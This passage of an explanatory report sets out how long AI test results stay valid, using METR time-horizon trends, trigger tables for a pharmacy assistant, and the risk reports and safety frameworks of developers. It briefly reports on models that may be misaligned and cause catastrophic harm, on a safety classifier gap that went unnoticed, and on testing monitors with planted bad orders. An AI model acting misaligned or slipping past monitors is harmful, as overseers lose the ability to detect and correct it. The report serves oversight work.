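In the earlier stability example, the service exceeded its acceptable failure rate when long tasks reached 4.1% of use. Suppose their share doubles every three months and new tests take two months to build and run. Work on the tests would then need to start when the share reaches 2.6%, so that they finish before it reaches 4.1%. If the failure rate might become unacceptable at a share as low as 3.0%, work would need to start at 1.9%, which a share starting at 1% would reach in under three months.

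A useful plan attaches an action to every trigger. For the pharmacy chain, it might look like this:

| Indicator | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of long agent tasks | 1.9% of use | Start the next round of long-task tests |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of tasks | Half the tested length | Extend the test suite |
| Referrals to pharmacists | 80% of daily capacity | Stop admitting new customers |
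| Planted bad orders that the monitor misses | Any | Require approval for every order |

The first three indicators can change before anyone is harmed. Waiting for serious failures would take much longer, since at a rate of one per million conversations the chain would see about one every five weeks.

The last row corresponds to the Thames indicator for the condition of the defences. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an 11-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. A broken monitor reports no problems, just like a working one with nothing to find. The chain can discover such a gap within a day by sending known bad orders through the live monitor daily, with dispatch disabled.

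Staged release is another form of monitoring, but each stage must be small enough that its failures are tolerable. After n uses without a failure, the upper limit on expected failures in the next m uses is 3m/n under the 3/n rule. That limit is three if the next stage has n uses, and 30 if it has ten times as many. Early customers may also be more careful or enthusiastic than later ones. Staged release works well for wrong answers that staff can correct, but badly for failures that must never happen.

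### How long a test suite lasts

If use grows at a known rate, an evaluator can give test results an expiry date:

time until outgrown = doubling time × log₂(tested length ÷ present length).

The best-known growth rate is for METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose the tasks people give a service lengthen at the same pace, and its test suite includes tasks up to four times as long as the longest they give it now. Their tasks would outgrow the suite after two doublings, or 7.2 months, so results from 1 December 2026 would expire in early July 2027. If a new suite takes six weeks to prepare, work on it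 should start in late May.

| Tested length, relative to present use | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months | 40 months |

METR found a doubling time of roughly seven months for 2019–2025. The choice between the first two columns matters more than most refinements of the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change would move the 7.2 months to 6.5 or 7.9. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The expiry calculation avoids that problem as long as the evaluator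 takes the present length from the service's own logs, because it then uses only the trend from METR.

AI systems can quickly outgrow a test suite, as METR's experience shows. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite in January, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, though it had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. On May 8, a little over three months after releasing the larger suite, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and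 could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The November update added much longer tasks.

A test suite that the conditions of use have outgrown may still produce a very good score, but with a very wide uncertainty interval. If the tests were meant to find failures, that score can easily give false reassurance.

### Why use may not keep pace with ability

The tasks people give AI systems may lengthen more slowly than METR's trend because real work is less tidy than a test. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check most of the answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to other fields. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed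 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. By Naam's reconstruction, the frontier time horizon at an 80% success rate was 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October. The ratios depend on converting scores from a different index into hours, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that users' results will follow the benchmark.

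The tasks people give a model can also lengthen faster than its ability grows. If a model can already complete a five-hour task and customers give it only ten-minute ones, task length could jump thirtyfold with no technical change when the owner removes an approval step or cuts the price. Claude Code's longest stretches of work, described earlier, grew at a rate that would double them about every three and a half months. That is close to METR's figure, although Anthropic measured the agent's working time and METR measures a person's.

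Forecasts of ability are uncertain too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March Cotra considered that much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on the new tasks. The task suites differ, but the January forecast now looks better than it did in March. An owner should therefore recalculate the expiry date from the logs every month, and let results expire early if the model, its tools or its permissions change.

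### Findings that rest on limited ability

Risk can be low because a model is unable to cause the harm, has no tendency to cause it, or is stopped by safeguards. The first reason can disappear because the next model is more capable, even if no one weakens a safeguard.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training or safeguards. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed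 or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

At METR's pace, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 between mid-July and the review's publication on October 20, and by about 2.5 by early December. The July finding therefore cannot simply be applied to December's models, although the risk did not necessarily grow by the same factor, since ability might matter little until it crosses some threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

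A finding can be partly out of date even for the models it covers. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Assessors have tried limiting how far a finding applies by date and by scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact dates of its assessment, February 16 to March 16. Anthropic's 2025 pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A finding that rests on limited ability needs both a date and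 a scope, because a date is easy to check but doesn't help if ability jumps suddenly, and using a scope to handle such a jump requires someone to judge whether each new model falls within it.

### What the EU code and developers' frameworks require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary guidance on meeting the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code doesn't set the margin's size, but the margin should allow for improvements in a model's ability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and ways round the safeguards.

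The leading developers' frameworks differ mainly in what prompts a new assessment. They revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Document | Margin | When to reassess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code (July 2025) | Required, with no fixed size | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions, and when a material change undermines the last assessment |
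| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Alert levels set below the dangerous level, adjusted to the rate of progress | Regularly, and early enough to raise an alert before a model reaches the dangerous level |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Judged case by case | New frontier models, and changes in deployment that make the last report inapplicable |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Judged in risk reports | Periodic risk reports, the second of which covers February to July 2026 |

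Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific. It required new tests whenever the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold, and at least every three months, with a buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase. Such figures are easy to audit, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do and does not measure what users do with the model.

The EU's six-month interval is short enough for the four-times suite if the margin has to cover no more than about a month of preparation, because at METR's pace task length grows 3.2-fold in six months and 3.8-fold in seven. One of the code's exceptions is for a model that hasn't changed since the last report. The use of a service can move beyond what was tested even when the model stays the same, so the code's separate trigger for material changes in use is important.

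A trigger is also weaker if nobody has promised to act on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to be badly chosen. The Environment Agency can also change its dates, but it publishes the new dates and the measurements behind them. An AI company could similarly reserve the right to revise a trigger but commit to restricting use until it has published its reasons.

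### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis are a recent example of restricting use instead of stopping it. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported a week later that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

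Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles through June had found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about closed freeways, which make up a tiny part of those miles. Whether or not Waymo had tested such closures, its cars did not handle these safely. By withdrawing from freeways, Waymo kept its cars away from such closures while continuing the uses for which it had good evidence.

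Waymo could enforce the limit in software because a car's map shows whether it is on a freeway. The pharmacy chain could also switch off bulk orders, but it couldn't switch off types of conversation that its assistant can't reliably recognise. The second pause in a year also suggests that an owner should set the conditions for restoring a permission before doing so. For Waymo, these might include passing simulated tests of closures with unfamiliar layouts and police directing traffic.

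### Cost and arbitrariness

Margins can be expensive. To measure human times for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task, METR would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $320,000 at $100 an hour. Much of this cost comes from measuring length in human time. An evaluator who only needs to know whether failures increase with length can count actions instead, though longer tasks still cost more to run and grade.

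Limits on use also reduce the owner's business. In the projected mix from the reweighting example, long agent tasks make up 10% of use and cause 40 of the 47 failures per 100,000 uses. Sending all of these tasks to staff at $5 each would cost $50,000 per 100,000 uses and prevent at most 40 failures, which is at least $1,250 per failure prevented. The limit is worthwhile if an average failure costs more than that, which is likely for dangerous doses but unlikely for clumsy wording. Unlike the height of a dike, the limit is easy to change, so the owner can start with a strict one and relax it as results come in.

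The objection that safety margins are arbitrary is harder to dismiss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so nobody can derive the correct margin from theory. Three feet of freeboard for levees was also partly a convention. The Corps of Engineers later tied it to probability, asking for at least 90% assurance that a levee with three feet of freeboard would contain the 1% flood, or 95% if the freeboard was two feet.

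An AI owner can work out a margin in a similar way. If retests happen every six months and take one month to prepare, and use doubles every 3.6 months, the tests have to reach about 3.8 times present use, which the owner could round up to a factor of four. An owner who expects use to double every seven months would get a factor of two. After several retests, the owner can compare actual growth with the growth each margin allowed for, and widen the next margin if use came close to the tested limit.

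Some harms are too severe for any such calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. For the pharmacy, the guarantee might be that software blocks every order above a lethal dose. The chain would keep that block whatever the latest failure rate, and test it on every retest date.
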